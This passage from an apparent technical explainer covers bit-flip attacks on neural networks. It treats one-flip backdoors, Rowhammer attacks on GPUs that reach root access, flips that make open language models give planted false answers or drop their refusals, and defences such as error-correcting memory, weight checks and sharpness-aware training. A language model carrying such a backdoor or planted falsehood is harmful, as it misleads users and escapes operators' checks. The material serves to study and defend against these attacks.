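The one-flip backdoor works like the three-input classifier, except that the value multiplied by the altered weight is nearly always small rather than always zero. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a unit in the last hidden layer usually outputs about 0.1, and a weight of 0.75 connects it to one class. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1.5. For an ordinary image, this adds 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075, to the class's score, which rarely changes the answer. The trigger raises the unit's output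 to 10, so the same flip adds 7.5.

The flip affects triggered images a hundred times more than ordinary ones because the unit is a hundred times more active on them. Li and colleagues choose the weight first and then fit the trigger to it, so they don't have to search for weights that happen to respond to a fixed trigger.

The illustration also shows why the patch-alone test is the right baseline. The trigger adds 10 × 0.75, or 7.5, to the class's score even without the flip, so the flip accounts for only half of the total increase of 15.

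Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight rarely wrecks an image classifier, as Hong and colleagues found with LeNet-5, but it can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 98.9% in quantised classifiers, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. The flipped weight stays within its layer's range, but the attacker can increase its effect by making the input to that weight large.

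### Why the last layer?

*Deep TROJ* (2024) notes that attacks of this kind mostly alter the final layer. When Rakin and colleagues searched for hidden attacks on their two CIFAR-10 networks, every bit flip they found was in that layer, although the search covered all layers. Attacks that destroy classifiers, by contrast, do well in the early layers.

Each weight in the last layer feeds the score of exactly one class, so changing that weight raises or lowers only that score. Changing a weight in an early layer alters signals that every class relies on. This does more damage, which is useful to an attacker who wants to break the network but makes the attack harder to hide.

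An attacker can also hide a change outside the last layer. When Rakin and colleagues excluded that layer from their search, their attacks still succeeded with fewer than 30 extra flips. In the VGG-16 networks, Chen and colleagues got better results by changing the biases of a convolutional layer.

### False answers from a language model

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) targeted specific answers from three open language models with 8 to 14 billion weights. They wanted each model to name the wrong person, such as John Adams, as the first president of the United States, and to call Chimborazo the highest mountain in the world. The attack used no trigger, so anyone who asked either question would get the false answer.

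Their attack loss covers only the key words of the false answer, such as the name. As in their single-flip attack, each round starts from a shortlist of 100 flips. The search then weighs how much each flip lowers the attack loss against how much it harms the model on unrelated material, either MMLU questions or encyclopedia text. In the main experiments, the search could flip bits only in the last layer, which scores every possible next word.

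The attack succeeded in all three models. The scores below are percentages for the 8-bit versions after the attack. The last column gives the TriviaQA score Guo and colleagues list for an earlier attack, which flipped 50 bits without aiming at a particular answer.

| Model | Flips | Reading comprehension (DROP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | TriviaQA after the earlier attack |
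|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13 | 56 | 65 | 36 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76 | 81 | 48 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62 | 65 | 52 | 71 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models keep high performance on unrelated tasks. They don't give scores from before the attack, so the table doesn't show whether this is true, and the last column gives reason to doubt it. An undamaged model presumably does at least as well as one with 50 flipped bits. If so, the attack lowered each model's general knowledge score by roughly 20 points or more, though general knowledge is the skill it was tampering with. This estimate is rough because the earlier scores may come from a slightly different test. The paper also lists the same Qwen3-8B scores once as 8-bit results and once as 16-bit results.

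The attack takes fewer bit flips when the model already considers the false answer fairly likely. Guo and colleagues chose names whose first word was among the model's 20 most likely at that point in its reply. Making Qwen3-8B answer "William Henry Harrison", the ninth president, took one flip, and "Chimborazo" took three. "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", which had no connection to the questions, took 8 and 14 flips separately and 32 together. Targeting both also caused larger side effects, with scores of 60% instead of 81% in mathematics and 32% instead of 48% in general knowledge.

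The penalty for side effects mattered most when the search could change any layer. In the DeepSeek model, nine flips were enough with the penalty. Without it, the search used all 50 flips it was allowed, never produced the false answers, and left the mathematics score at 4%. The early flips did so much damage that the model collapsed before the attacker could steer it. In Llama, even the penalty didn't help. Four flips anywhere in the model produced the false answers but reduced the mathematics score to zero, so the attack on the last layer was a much better hijack, even though it took 13 flips.

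Guo and colleagues also cite earlier work which reports that a small number of flips can remove a language model's refusals.

### What the attacker needs

All of these attackers have the network's weights, and they need little data. Chen and colleagues reached 95.7% success on CIFAR-10 with 64 clean images, and Li and colleagues assume only a small set of ordinary samples. For a language model, Guo and colleagues needed two target questions, a few related ones and public test material. The weights of all three of their models are free to download, so an attacker could run the whole search for these models on their own computers.

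Changing the weights of a running copy is harder. The flip counts generally come from searches that assume any bit can be flipped, but *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that real memory doesn't allow this. An attacker using a backdoor must also get the trigger into the input later, whereas the hen and first-president attacks work once the weights are changed.

### How far does a hijack reach?

Researchers routinely test a backdoor by adding its trigger to images that weren't used in the search for which weights to alter. Success rates above 90% show that the trigger works largely regardless of what else is in the image. Researchers have done much less to find out what other inputs activate the backdoor.

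In the three-input classifier, the dog (1, 3, x₃) is classified as a cat whenever x₃ exceeds 0.2, whether a faint trigger, a strong one or something else raised it. A one-flip backdoor should behave similarly, since any image that activates the chosen unit will raise the score of the attacker's class. Clean accuracy barely falls, so this seldom happens on test images. But test images come from the same collection as the training images, and photographs taken in fog or with a faulty camera might activate units that ordinary images don't.

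The language-model results leave even more questions unanswered. Guo and colleagues guarded four neighbouring questions, two for each target, and didn't test whether the false answers survived when the targets were reworded. It is therefore unclear whether the flips linked John Adams to the idea of the first president or only to one wording of the question. A link to the idea should also cause errors in unguarded questions about Washington, which would partly explain the low general-knowledge scores. If the link is only to the wording, a user could avoid the false answer by rephrasing the question.

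## Can these attacks be carried out on real hardware, and what stops them?

Researchers can simulate a bit flip by editing their own copy of a network, but attacking a network that somebody else is running requires altering another program's memory. Most demonstrations use Rowhammer, a memory fault that ordinary software on the same machine can trigger.

### What Rowhammer can and can't change

Main memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row makes the cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. After enough accesses between two refreshes, a weak cell loses so much charge that its bit flips. The attacker's program never writes to that cell, so the usual barriers between programs don't prevent the flip. Newer memory chips refresh the neighbours of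 heavily used rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this.

An attacker can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells, and a weak cell generally flips in only one direction. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak, and *ROBBIN* cites an estimate that 0.05% of cells are vulnerable. Operating systems divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. An attacker who has mapped the weak cells can try to get a page of weights placed so that one of those cells holds a bit whose flip would damage the network.

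Suppose a machine has 262,000 pages of memory and 0.05% of its cells are weak, half of them able to flip from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0. For any one bit the attacker wants to flip, about 65 pages have a suitable weak cell in the right position. For two bits in the same page of weights, the expected number of suitable pages is 0.016, so there is usually none. An attack designed on paper may therefore be impossible on a given machine. Each page also has about 16 weak cells, so hammering it may flip bits that the attacker wanted to leave alone.

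### Attacks on the weights

In 2020, *DeepHammer* reported the first hardware attack on quantised networks. The researchers used a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory, both already old by then. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same machine, knew the weights and could read the file containing them. Mapping the weak cells took about five hours for each of the memory's 16 banks. The researchers then ran a version of progressive bit search that considered only flips the memory could produce.

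In tests on 12 combinations of network and dataset, between 2 and 24 bit flips reduced each network to roughly the accuracy of guessing. MobileNet-V2 fell from 72.0% to 0.2% on ImageNet after two flips. After preparation, every attack took less than ten minutes.

ResNet-50 took 23 flips, about twice the median of 11 in Rakin and colleagues' simulations. The limits of the memory may not explain the difference, because *DeepHammer* needed 21 flips with those limits and 20 without them for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

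The researchers also simulated the attack on sturdier memory by assuming that only a fraction of their 600,000 weak cells existed. With 0.1% of them, or about 600 cells, the attack still ruined AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. A small network is safer in one respect, because it gives the attacker fewer bits to choose from. The attacker can match each weak cell with any page of the network, so 600 cells can reach up to nine million bits in AlexNet, which fills about 15,000 pages, but only about 40,000 in ResNet-20, which fills 66.

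These results indicate that harmful combinations of bit flips are plentiful in these networks. The positions of the weak cells are unrelated to the network's gradient, yet a search restricted to those cells found destructive combinations. In another test, on VGG-16, the researchers marked the most damaging bits as protected and searched again. After ten rounds, the attack worked almost as well as before.

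Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended the attack to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They hammered four banks of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and found only eight bits that flipped. Flipping just one of them reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 with 16-bit floating-point weights from 80.26% to 0.02%.

Lin and colleagues loaded the network at up to 50 random positions in memory instead of searching for a critical weight. The same weak cell fell on a different weight each time, and they reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a network's accuracy. This worked because the cell lined up with the top exponent bit of whichever weight landed there, and Hong and colleagues had found that flipping that bit is harmful in roughly half of all weights. Only two of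 the four weak cells that Lin and colleagues tried lined up with the exponent. Flips in the other two changed less important bits and did almost nothing.

For the attack to work, the attacker and the victim had to take turns on the same GPU, error correction had to be off, and the software had to reuse freed memory promptly. The same method produced no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

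Unwanted flips do more damage to attacks that hide a backdoor, because these attacks have to preserve the network's other answers. *ROBBIN* tested Li and colleagues' one-flip backdoor on three DDR4 memory modules. The results below are for a 32-bit VGG-16 whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.3% before the attack.

| Memory module | Pages with weak cells (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Clean accuracy after attack (%) |
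|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1 | 77.3 | 75.2 |
| Micron | 36.7 | 85.6 | 52.5 |
| Samsung | 60.9 | 70.1 | 66.7 |

Li and colleagues reported an average accuracy loss of 0.06%. An earlier attack, Don't Knock, aimed to flip one bit in each of about 100 pages of an 8-bit VGG-16, but it flipped between 539 and 3,409 bits on the memory modules tested. The researchers who made this comparison were promoting a rival method, and *DeepHammer* had used a technique to suppress such extra flips, so other attackers might do better.

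*ROBBIN* accounts for the extra flips when choosing where in memory to put each page of weights. It tries up to 20 places per page, applies every flip that the memory would produce there, and keeps the place that most strengthens the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy too far. Backdoor success was close to or above 90% for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. The 8-bit versions took 70 to 434 flips.

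However, the trigger alone accounted for much of the attack's success. On the Micron module, it succeeded against the 8-bit ResNet-20 62% of the time before any weights were changed and 95% of the time after the flips. The attack also lowered that network's clean accuracy from about 91% to 86%, a drop an operator might notice when measuring accuracy.

Some processors have a built-in GPU that shares the main memory. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used the same method on an Intel chip of this kind, altering the weights from the main processor while the network ran on the GPU. Across six versions of three image classifiers, the backdoor worked 88.9% of the time and clean accuracy was 86.3%, on average. But the attacker had to pause the victim's program twice at exact moments, and Linux doesn't normally let one ordinary user pause another's programs.

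All four demonstrations used classifiers of images or spoken commands. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a Rowhammer attack on the language model GPT-2 that reduced its accuracy from 78% to below 5% by replacing whole blocks of weights.

### Attacks that take over the machine

An attacker can also target page tables, the records that map a program's memory addresses to physical locations. Changing one bit in a page table can give a program access to someone else's memory. If the attacker can then rewrite the page tables, they can change any of the weights and don't need to search for critical bits.

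*GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrated such an attack on NVIDIA GPUs. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of its authors, said in a post reported by The Hacker News (2026) that a program without special privileges gained control of the GPU's memory, then exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to get full administrative (root) access to the computer. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on.

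An attacker with this kind of access can ruin a network without changing its weights, so a check on the stored weights would not reveal the attack. VPN Central's *GPUBreach can turn a GPU Rowhammer flaw into full system compromise* reports that the researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% by changing one branch in the library code that performs its calculations.

GDDRHammer, another attack from spring 2026, also gained root access, but only with the IOMMU off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDDRHammer produced about 95 flips per memory bank on an A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. The paper's own attack, published in August, produced more than 14,000. With error correction off, it could take over a machine in about a minute on each of four NVIDIA workstation cards, including the time spent finding suitable flips. The attacker needed only permission to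 run programs on the GPU.

Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the type of memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100. They suggest that different built-in protections may be responsible, so a new hammering method could still cause flips on these cards.

### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

No such attack on a working AI service is publicly known. Root (2026), writing about GPUThor for the security company Kaspersky on 8 September, called this kind of attack "largely theoretical". The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because flipped weights exist only in memory and disappear when the operator reloads the network from disk. An investigator who examines the reloaded copy will find no flipped weights.

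NVIDIA had advised customers to turn on error correction to protect against GPUHammer. The GPUThor researchers told the company in April 2026 that this wasn't enough, and NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a computing network for scientists, passed the guidance to its members on 25 August and noted that the problem had no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* adds that no patch was being deployed. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November. CyberInsider reports that Google paid a bug bounty for the earlier GPUBreach findings.

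### Error-correcting memory and safer placement

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, one check byte protects each 16 bytes, which lets the hardware repair any single flip and detect any two. Three flips in the same 16 bytes can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports no problem. *GPUHammer* (Lin et al.) found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. ECC also takes up about 6% of the memory.

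ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks because their flips almost never fell close together. If flips land at random, the number of pairs within the same 16 bytes grows with the square of the number of flips. At GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the chance of any such pair in four banks is less than one in a million. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, random placement would give about 49 pairs in four banks, and the researchers found 53 with ECC off.

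With ECC on, hammering four banks for about a day each produced 94 detected errors and one silent error. The silent error allowed root access even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors could also be exploited because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a fault. This was long enough to take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off. Both attacks required about four days of preparation and a GPU with no other users.

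ECC remains much better protection for weights than for page tables. When it detects a double flip, it shuts down the GPU, so the network soon stops instead of giving wrong answers for hours. An attacker who wants to change weights unnoticed needs a triple flip, and the researchers found only one on the A6000. But the shutdowns also do harm. They happened about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that they would make a cloud machine unavailable for over a fifth of the day. Stronger codes can tolerate more flips but use more memory and bandwidth.

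Operators can also keep weights out of memory pages with weak cells. *ROBBIN* reports that blocking every page with a known weak cell on the Micron module returned clean accuracy to 91% and reduced backdoor success to what the trigger achieved alone. This defense requires a complete map of the weak cells, and it would rule out 7.1% of the pages on the SK Hynix module and 60.9% on the Samsung one. Since the attack used no more than 130 pages, blocking only the worst pages might sacrifice less memory, but an attacker could adapt to that.

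Another option is to give each customer a separate section of the GPU's memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues expect this to prevent one customer from hammering another's weights, but to make sharing less flexible.

### Checking and repairing the weights

Software can check the weights for changes and repair them. Karamat and colleagues describe a method for vision transformers that replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If a single bit flips, the total becomes odd and the software sets that weight to zero. Accuracy stays above 85% when two bits in 100,000 flip. The method slightly reduces each weight's precision and misses any weight in which two bits flip. Zeroing is also risky in a language model, where zeroing one super weight can do as much damage as flipping a bit in it.

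LM-Fix, designed for language models, regularly runs a fixed test input through the network and compares the result with a stored reference. If they differ, it locates the altered weights and recalculates them from backup data, which takes up to 5% more memory. But it can miss a flip that hardly changes the result for that input, such as one that plants a well-hidden backdoor.

Karamat and colleagues try to find the damage after it has happened. If a clean copy of the model is available, their BitFlipScope compares the internal signals of the two to find where they start to differ. It then compares the weights only in that area, which avoids reading and transferring billions of weights.

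Without a clean copy, the software can only identify which block of a transformer is faulty. Each block adds its output F(h) to the incoming signal h, so the software multiplies F(h) by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures how much the loss changes. Suppose a healthy block adds 1 to a signal of 10 and a damaged one adds 100. With a factor of 1.4, the healthy block's result rises from 11 to 11.4, and the damaged block's from 110 to 150. The block whose scaling changes the loss most is the suspect. Reducing its contribution can restore some of the model's performance, but also weakens everything else the block does. The method looks for unusual changes in the loss, so it probably won't find a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

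### Can a network be built to withstand flips?

Storing weights with fewer bits limits how far a single bit flip can change a weight. *DeepHammer* found that 99% of single-bit flips in an 8-bit classifier caused no visible loss of accuracy. But when the attacker chose which bits to flip, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights helped protect LLaMA 3 and did not consistently help Rakin and colleagues' image classifiers.

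Binary weights are the extreme case of this approach. Every weight in a group is either +s or −s, so flipping a weight's bit always changes it by 2s. No bit position matters more than another, and an attacker can't target an unusually large weight. Binary weights are less precise, however, and a unit can still depend heavily on one large *activation*, the problem that Rotated Robustness addresses. The shared scale s also needs protection, because a flip there changes every weight in the group.

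Widening the network helped a little in *DeepHammer*. A ResNet-20 with layers twice as wide had 14.2% accuracy after 30 flips, while the standard version fell to 10.9% after 21. Both are close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the wider network needs more memory and computation.

Formal verification aims to prove that no permitted set of flips can change a network's answer on given inputs. Zhang and colleagues developed it for quantised networks, where an 8-bit weight can take only eight other values after a single flip. But ResNet-18 still has 93 million possible single flips and about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs, so a practical verifier has to calculate bounds that cover many cases at once. Loose bounds may fail to prove that a network is safe even when it is. A proof applies only to the inputs and the number of flips it covers, so a guarantee against one or two flips wouldn't cover the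 70 or more in *ROBBIN*'s attacks on 8-bit networks.

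## What happens when training itself searches for harmful weight perturbations?

Error-correcting memory and weight checks protect a network after training, but training can also prepare it for altered weights. Before each update, the training program searches for a small, harmful change to the weights, then updates them so that this change would do less damage. If small weight changes are generally harmless, the search should find little to correct.

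Ordinary training looks for weights **w** with a low loss L(**w**). Training with a search has a min-max objective instead:

min over **w** of [ max over ‖**a**‖ ≤ r of L(**w** + **a**) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights, and training seeks to minimize it. Practical methods use the gradient to estimate where this maximum occurs, as attacks do.

### One step of sharpness-aware minimisation

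Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method of this kind known as SAM. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of training examples.
2. Rescale the gradient to length r and add it to the weights, which gives a nearby bad point.
3. Compute a new gradient at that point, on the same batch.
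4. Go back to the original weights and move them a small step against the new gradient.

The loss ½(100w₁² + w₂²) is sharp in w₁ and shallow in w₂. At w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1, the loss is 1.00 and the gradient is (10, 1). A SAM perturbation of length r = 0.05 moves the weights to about (0.150, 1.005), where the loss is 1.63 and the gradient is about (14.98, 1.005). A random step of the same length would raise the loss only to about 1.06 on average.

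The climb increases the gradient by about 50% in the sharp direction and by 0.5% in the shallow one, so SAM mainly enlarges the step in the sharp direction. With a learning rate of 0.005, an ordinary step takes w₁ from 0.1 to 0.05, and a SAM step takes it to about 0.025. Both steps take w₂ to about 0.995.

SAM computes two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training. An exact derivative of the estimated worst loss would include another term, because the perturbation depends on the weights. Foret and colleagues leave that term out to save time. When they included it in an early experiment, the results were unexpectedly worse.

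### How the weights reach a flatter place

The bowl in this example has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM can't find a flatter spot in it. Real networks have many minima, and some are much sharper than others.

A simple network multiplies its input by a weight u, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight v. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1. When both weights are positive, the loss is (uv − 1)², and its minima form a valley along the curve uv = 1. The largest Hessian eigenvalue there is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

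Suppose training has reached the sharp part of the valley and alternates between its two sides, at (10, 0.101) and (10, 0.099). The ordinary gradient for u is 0.00202 on the first side and −0.00198 on the second, so the two almost cancel. With r = 0.05, SAM's gradient for u is 0.154 on the first side and −0.050 on the second, so its steps lower u overall. As u falls, v rises to keep the product uv at 1, and the weights move along the valley towards its flattest point, (1, 1).

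### What SAM gains

Foret and colleagues wanted networks that generalise, or do well on new data. A bound on the loss on new data motivated their method. With high probability, that loss is at most the worst training loss within a distance r of the weights **w**, plus a term that grows with ‖**w**‖²/r². Their method replaces this term with the usual penalty on large weights, so the bound doesn't directly guarantee anything about the networks they trained.

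"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" compared SAM with ordinary training on many image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes), it allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data, to make up for SAM's extra computation. The ImageNet figures below are the best results from three training lengths.

| Network and data | Test error without SAM (%) | Test error with SAM (%) |
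|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Doubling training from 200 to 400 passes through ImageNet raised ResNet-152's error from 20.3% to 20.9% under ordinary training but lowered it slightly under SAM. SAM helped most when the researchers replaced training labels with wrong ones. With 80% of CIFAR-10's training labels corrupted, a ResNet-32 trained the ordinary way reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, while one trained with SAM reached 77.9%.

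SAM also reduced sharpness. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. At a minimum of the loss, an attacker would therefore have to move the weights about five times as far (√24) along the sharpest direction to raise the loss by the same amount. SAM made the spectrum more even too, reducing the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest from 11.4 to 2.6.

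It's less clear that the smaller curvature *causes* the better accuracy. The objective in the bound concerns the worst perturbation for the whole training set, but Foret and colleagues found that SAM works better when it computes a separate perturbation for each small group of examples. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, had SAM choose its perturbation on one batch of images and compute the update on another. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.5% to 78.3%, almost the same as the 78.1% from ordinary training. A perturbation that is harmful for one batch seems to be little better than noise for the next. If SAM worked simply by finding perturbations that are harmful for the whole training set, changing the batch shouldn't have removed nearly all of its benefit.

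### Attacking the inputs and the weights together

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) applied a similar search to adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly after an attack alters them. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 84% on its training images and 43% on test images.

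Wu and colleagues' method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), perturbs both the images and the weights before each update. It first alters every image in the batch to raise the loss, usually in ten small gradient steps. It then keeps those images fixed and moves the weights in the direction that raises the average loss on them. Finally, it computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and, like SAM, applies it to the original ones.

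Each image gets its own alteration, but all the images in a batch share one weight perturbation, which therefore has to be harmful to the batch as a whole. The change in each layer can be at most a fraction γ of the norm of that layer's weights, where γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01. AWP increases training time by only about 8%, because it adds one gradient computation to the roughly eleven that adversarial training already does per update.

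The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 when an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is the accuracy at the end.

| Images | Best, without AWP (%) | Best, with AWP (%) | Final, without AWP (%) | Final, with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53.4 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 44.4 | 54.7 |
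| CIFAR-100 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 30.3 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raises the best robust accuracy during training by 2.6 points and the final value by 10.3. It mostly prevents this accuracy from declining late in training, and stopping training at the right moment would already give much of that benefit.

The smaller gain remains under AutoAttack, a harder test that combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. On this test, AWP raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% with plain adversarial training, and from 53.1% to 56.2% with a variant called TRADES.

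Wu and colleagues also found that flatness correlates with a small gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A small gap doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, though. Of all the methods compared, stopping adversarial training early produced networks with the flattest loss around their weights, but not the highest robust accuracy, because they hadn't fully learned the training images.

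*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) tries to explain why SAM gives some protection against adversarial inputs even though it trains on unmodified images. One reason to expect this is that, for any single image, a change to the weights can have the same effect as a change to the input. If a unit multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, raising the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, and so does raising the weight by 0.15. However, the changes to the images in the paper's test were small, with a length of 32/255, a quarter of what Wu and colleagues allowed when they limited length.

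### Is the worst perturbation the best one to train on?

A more harmful weight perturbation doesn't always improve training. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) varied which images the weight attack could use. When they perturbed the weights only against images with a low loss, which the network already classified fairly well, robust accuracy stopped declining late in training. Perturbing the weights against images with a high loss didn't prevent the decline, and it lowered robust accuracy.

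They turned this into a rule that the search stops raising the loss of any image whose loss is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to the network giving the right class a probability of about 18%. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the best robust accuracy to 58.6%, compared with 55.5% for AWP and 52.3% for plain adversarial training.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. Against the same attack with 20 gradient steps, a WideResNet's robust accuracy was 62.9% with the threshold and 58.6% with AWP. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which targets the gap between class scores, it was 56.6% and 55.8%. An attacker can choose the stronger attack, so 0.8 points is the safer estimate of the gain. With TRADES, the threshold's gain against the Carlini-Wagner attack was larger, at about 2.2 points. The worst-case perturbation is therefore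 probably not the best choice for training, but still a reasonable one.

Yu and colleagues also trained networks with weight perturbations of different sizes. Small perturbations helped slightly, but large ones considerably reduced the best robust accuracy. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, and that resisting large weight changes uses capacity needed to resist altered images.

### Could random noise do the same job?

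Adding random noise to the weights before computing each gradient takes less compute than searching for a harmful perturbation, because it needs only one gradient per update. But a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the harmful ones, so the noise has to be far larger than an adversarial perturbation to have an effect.

Li and colleagues found that, in a trained ResNet-18, random noise needed roughly a hundred times the norm of an adversarial perturbation to raise the training loss by the same amount. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in an adversarially trained network. An adversarial perturbation with 0.5% of the norm of each layer's weights raised the loss sharply, while random noise did so only when its norm was about equal to that of the weights.

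The sizes that work in training differ just as much. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best radius for SAM was between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the network and the data. For random noise on CIFAR-10, the best standard deviation for each weight was 0.01 times the length of its filter, the set of weights that produces one channel. A filter in the last block of a ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, so the length of the noise across the whole filter is about 0.01 × √4,608, or 68%, of the filter's own length.

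Noise this large interferes with learning. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the average squared gradient during training, and one of its terms, 2β²σ²d, doesn't shrink however long training lasts. Here σ²d is the expected squared length of the noise, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. In adversarial training, Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from noise up to 30% of the weights' length, and harm from 60% upwards.

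Li and colleagues cut the persistent term to a quarter of its size by averaging two gradients, one computed with noise and one without. Training can then tolerate more noise. The table shows test accuracy.

| Network and data | Ordinary (%) | SAM (%) | Random noise (%) | Noise averaged with ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
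| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.6 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 68.1 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

The averaged method beats SAM in three of the four rows without searching for a harmful direction. Its two gradients come from different batches, so each update uses twice as many images, but this advantage doesn't seem to explain the result. A slightly improved version that used the same batch for both gradients still reached 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. SAM's better accuracy is therefore poor evidence that harmful directions hurt networks when nobody searches for them, because perturbations that mostly miss those directions improve accuracy about as much.

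Training with random weight noise and training with SAM produce different loss surfaces around the final weights. When Li and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions, networks trained with plain random noise looked even flatter than those trained with SAM. Yet their largest Hessian eigenvalues were much larger than SAM's, though smaller than those from ordinary training. Random noise lowers the average curvature but leaves more of the steep directions in place than SAM does, as expected, since these directions are few and random noise rarely points along them. The best version of the random-noise method, which also adds less noise to weights with large past gradients, produced a smaller top eigenvalue than SAM.

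### The same network can be sharp or flat

In the two-weight ReLU network, SAM moved the weights from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), which cut the largest eigenvalue from about 200 to 4. But the network computes the same function at both points, returning positive inputs unchanged and zero for negative ones, so its performance on new data is also the same.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, before SAM existed. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves every output unchanged. However, it multiplies the curvature along the weights of the first of these layers by 1/α² and along those of the second by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can therefore be made as sharp as one likes without changing the network's outputs.

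Other definitions of sharpness have the same problem. If we define it as the worst loss within a distance r, we can shrink the first layer until its weights have a total length of r, and enlarge the next layer to compensate. A perturbation of length r can then set the first layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues also show that the region in which the loss stays nearly constant has infinite volume around every minimum of such a network. They couldn't find a similar counterexample for the worst loss within a randomly chosen subspace.

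The objection is a serious problem for the claim that flatness explains generalisation, but much less of one for the claim that networks are fragile. If v rises by 0.05, the output for an input of 1 changes from 1 to 1.5 with weights (10, 0.1), but only to 1.05 with weights (1, 1). An attacker who can change stored weights by a fixed amount can therefore do more damage to the unbalanced network. Similarly, rotating the weights of a language model left its function unchanged but made a single bit flip much less damaging.

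Rescaling also makes Foret and colleagues' drop from 24 to 1.0 harder to interpret, because some of it could come from better-balanced layers rather than a different function.

### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

An obvious fix is to make the perturbation budget relative to the size of the weights. AWP does this for each layer, and Wu and colleagues cite rescaling as one reason. With γ = 0.01, the weights (10, 0.1) can rise to (10.1, 0.101) and the weights (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01). The output is 1.0201 in both cases, so the two settings now count as equally sharp.

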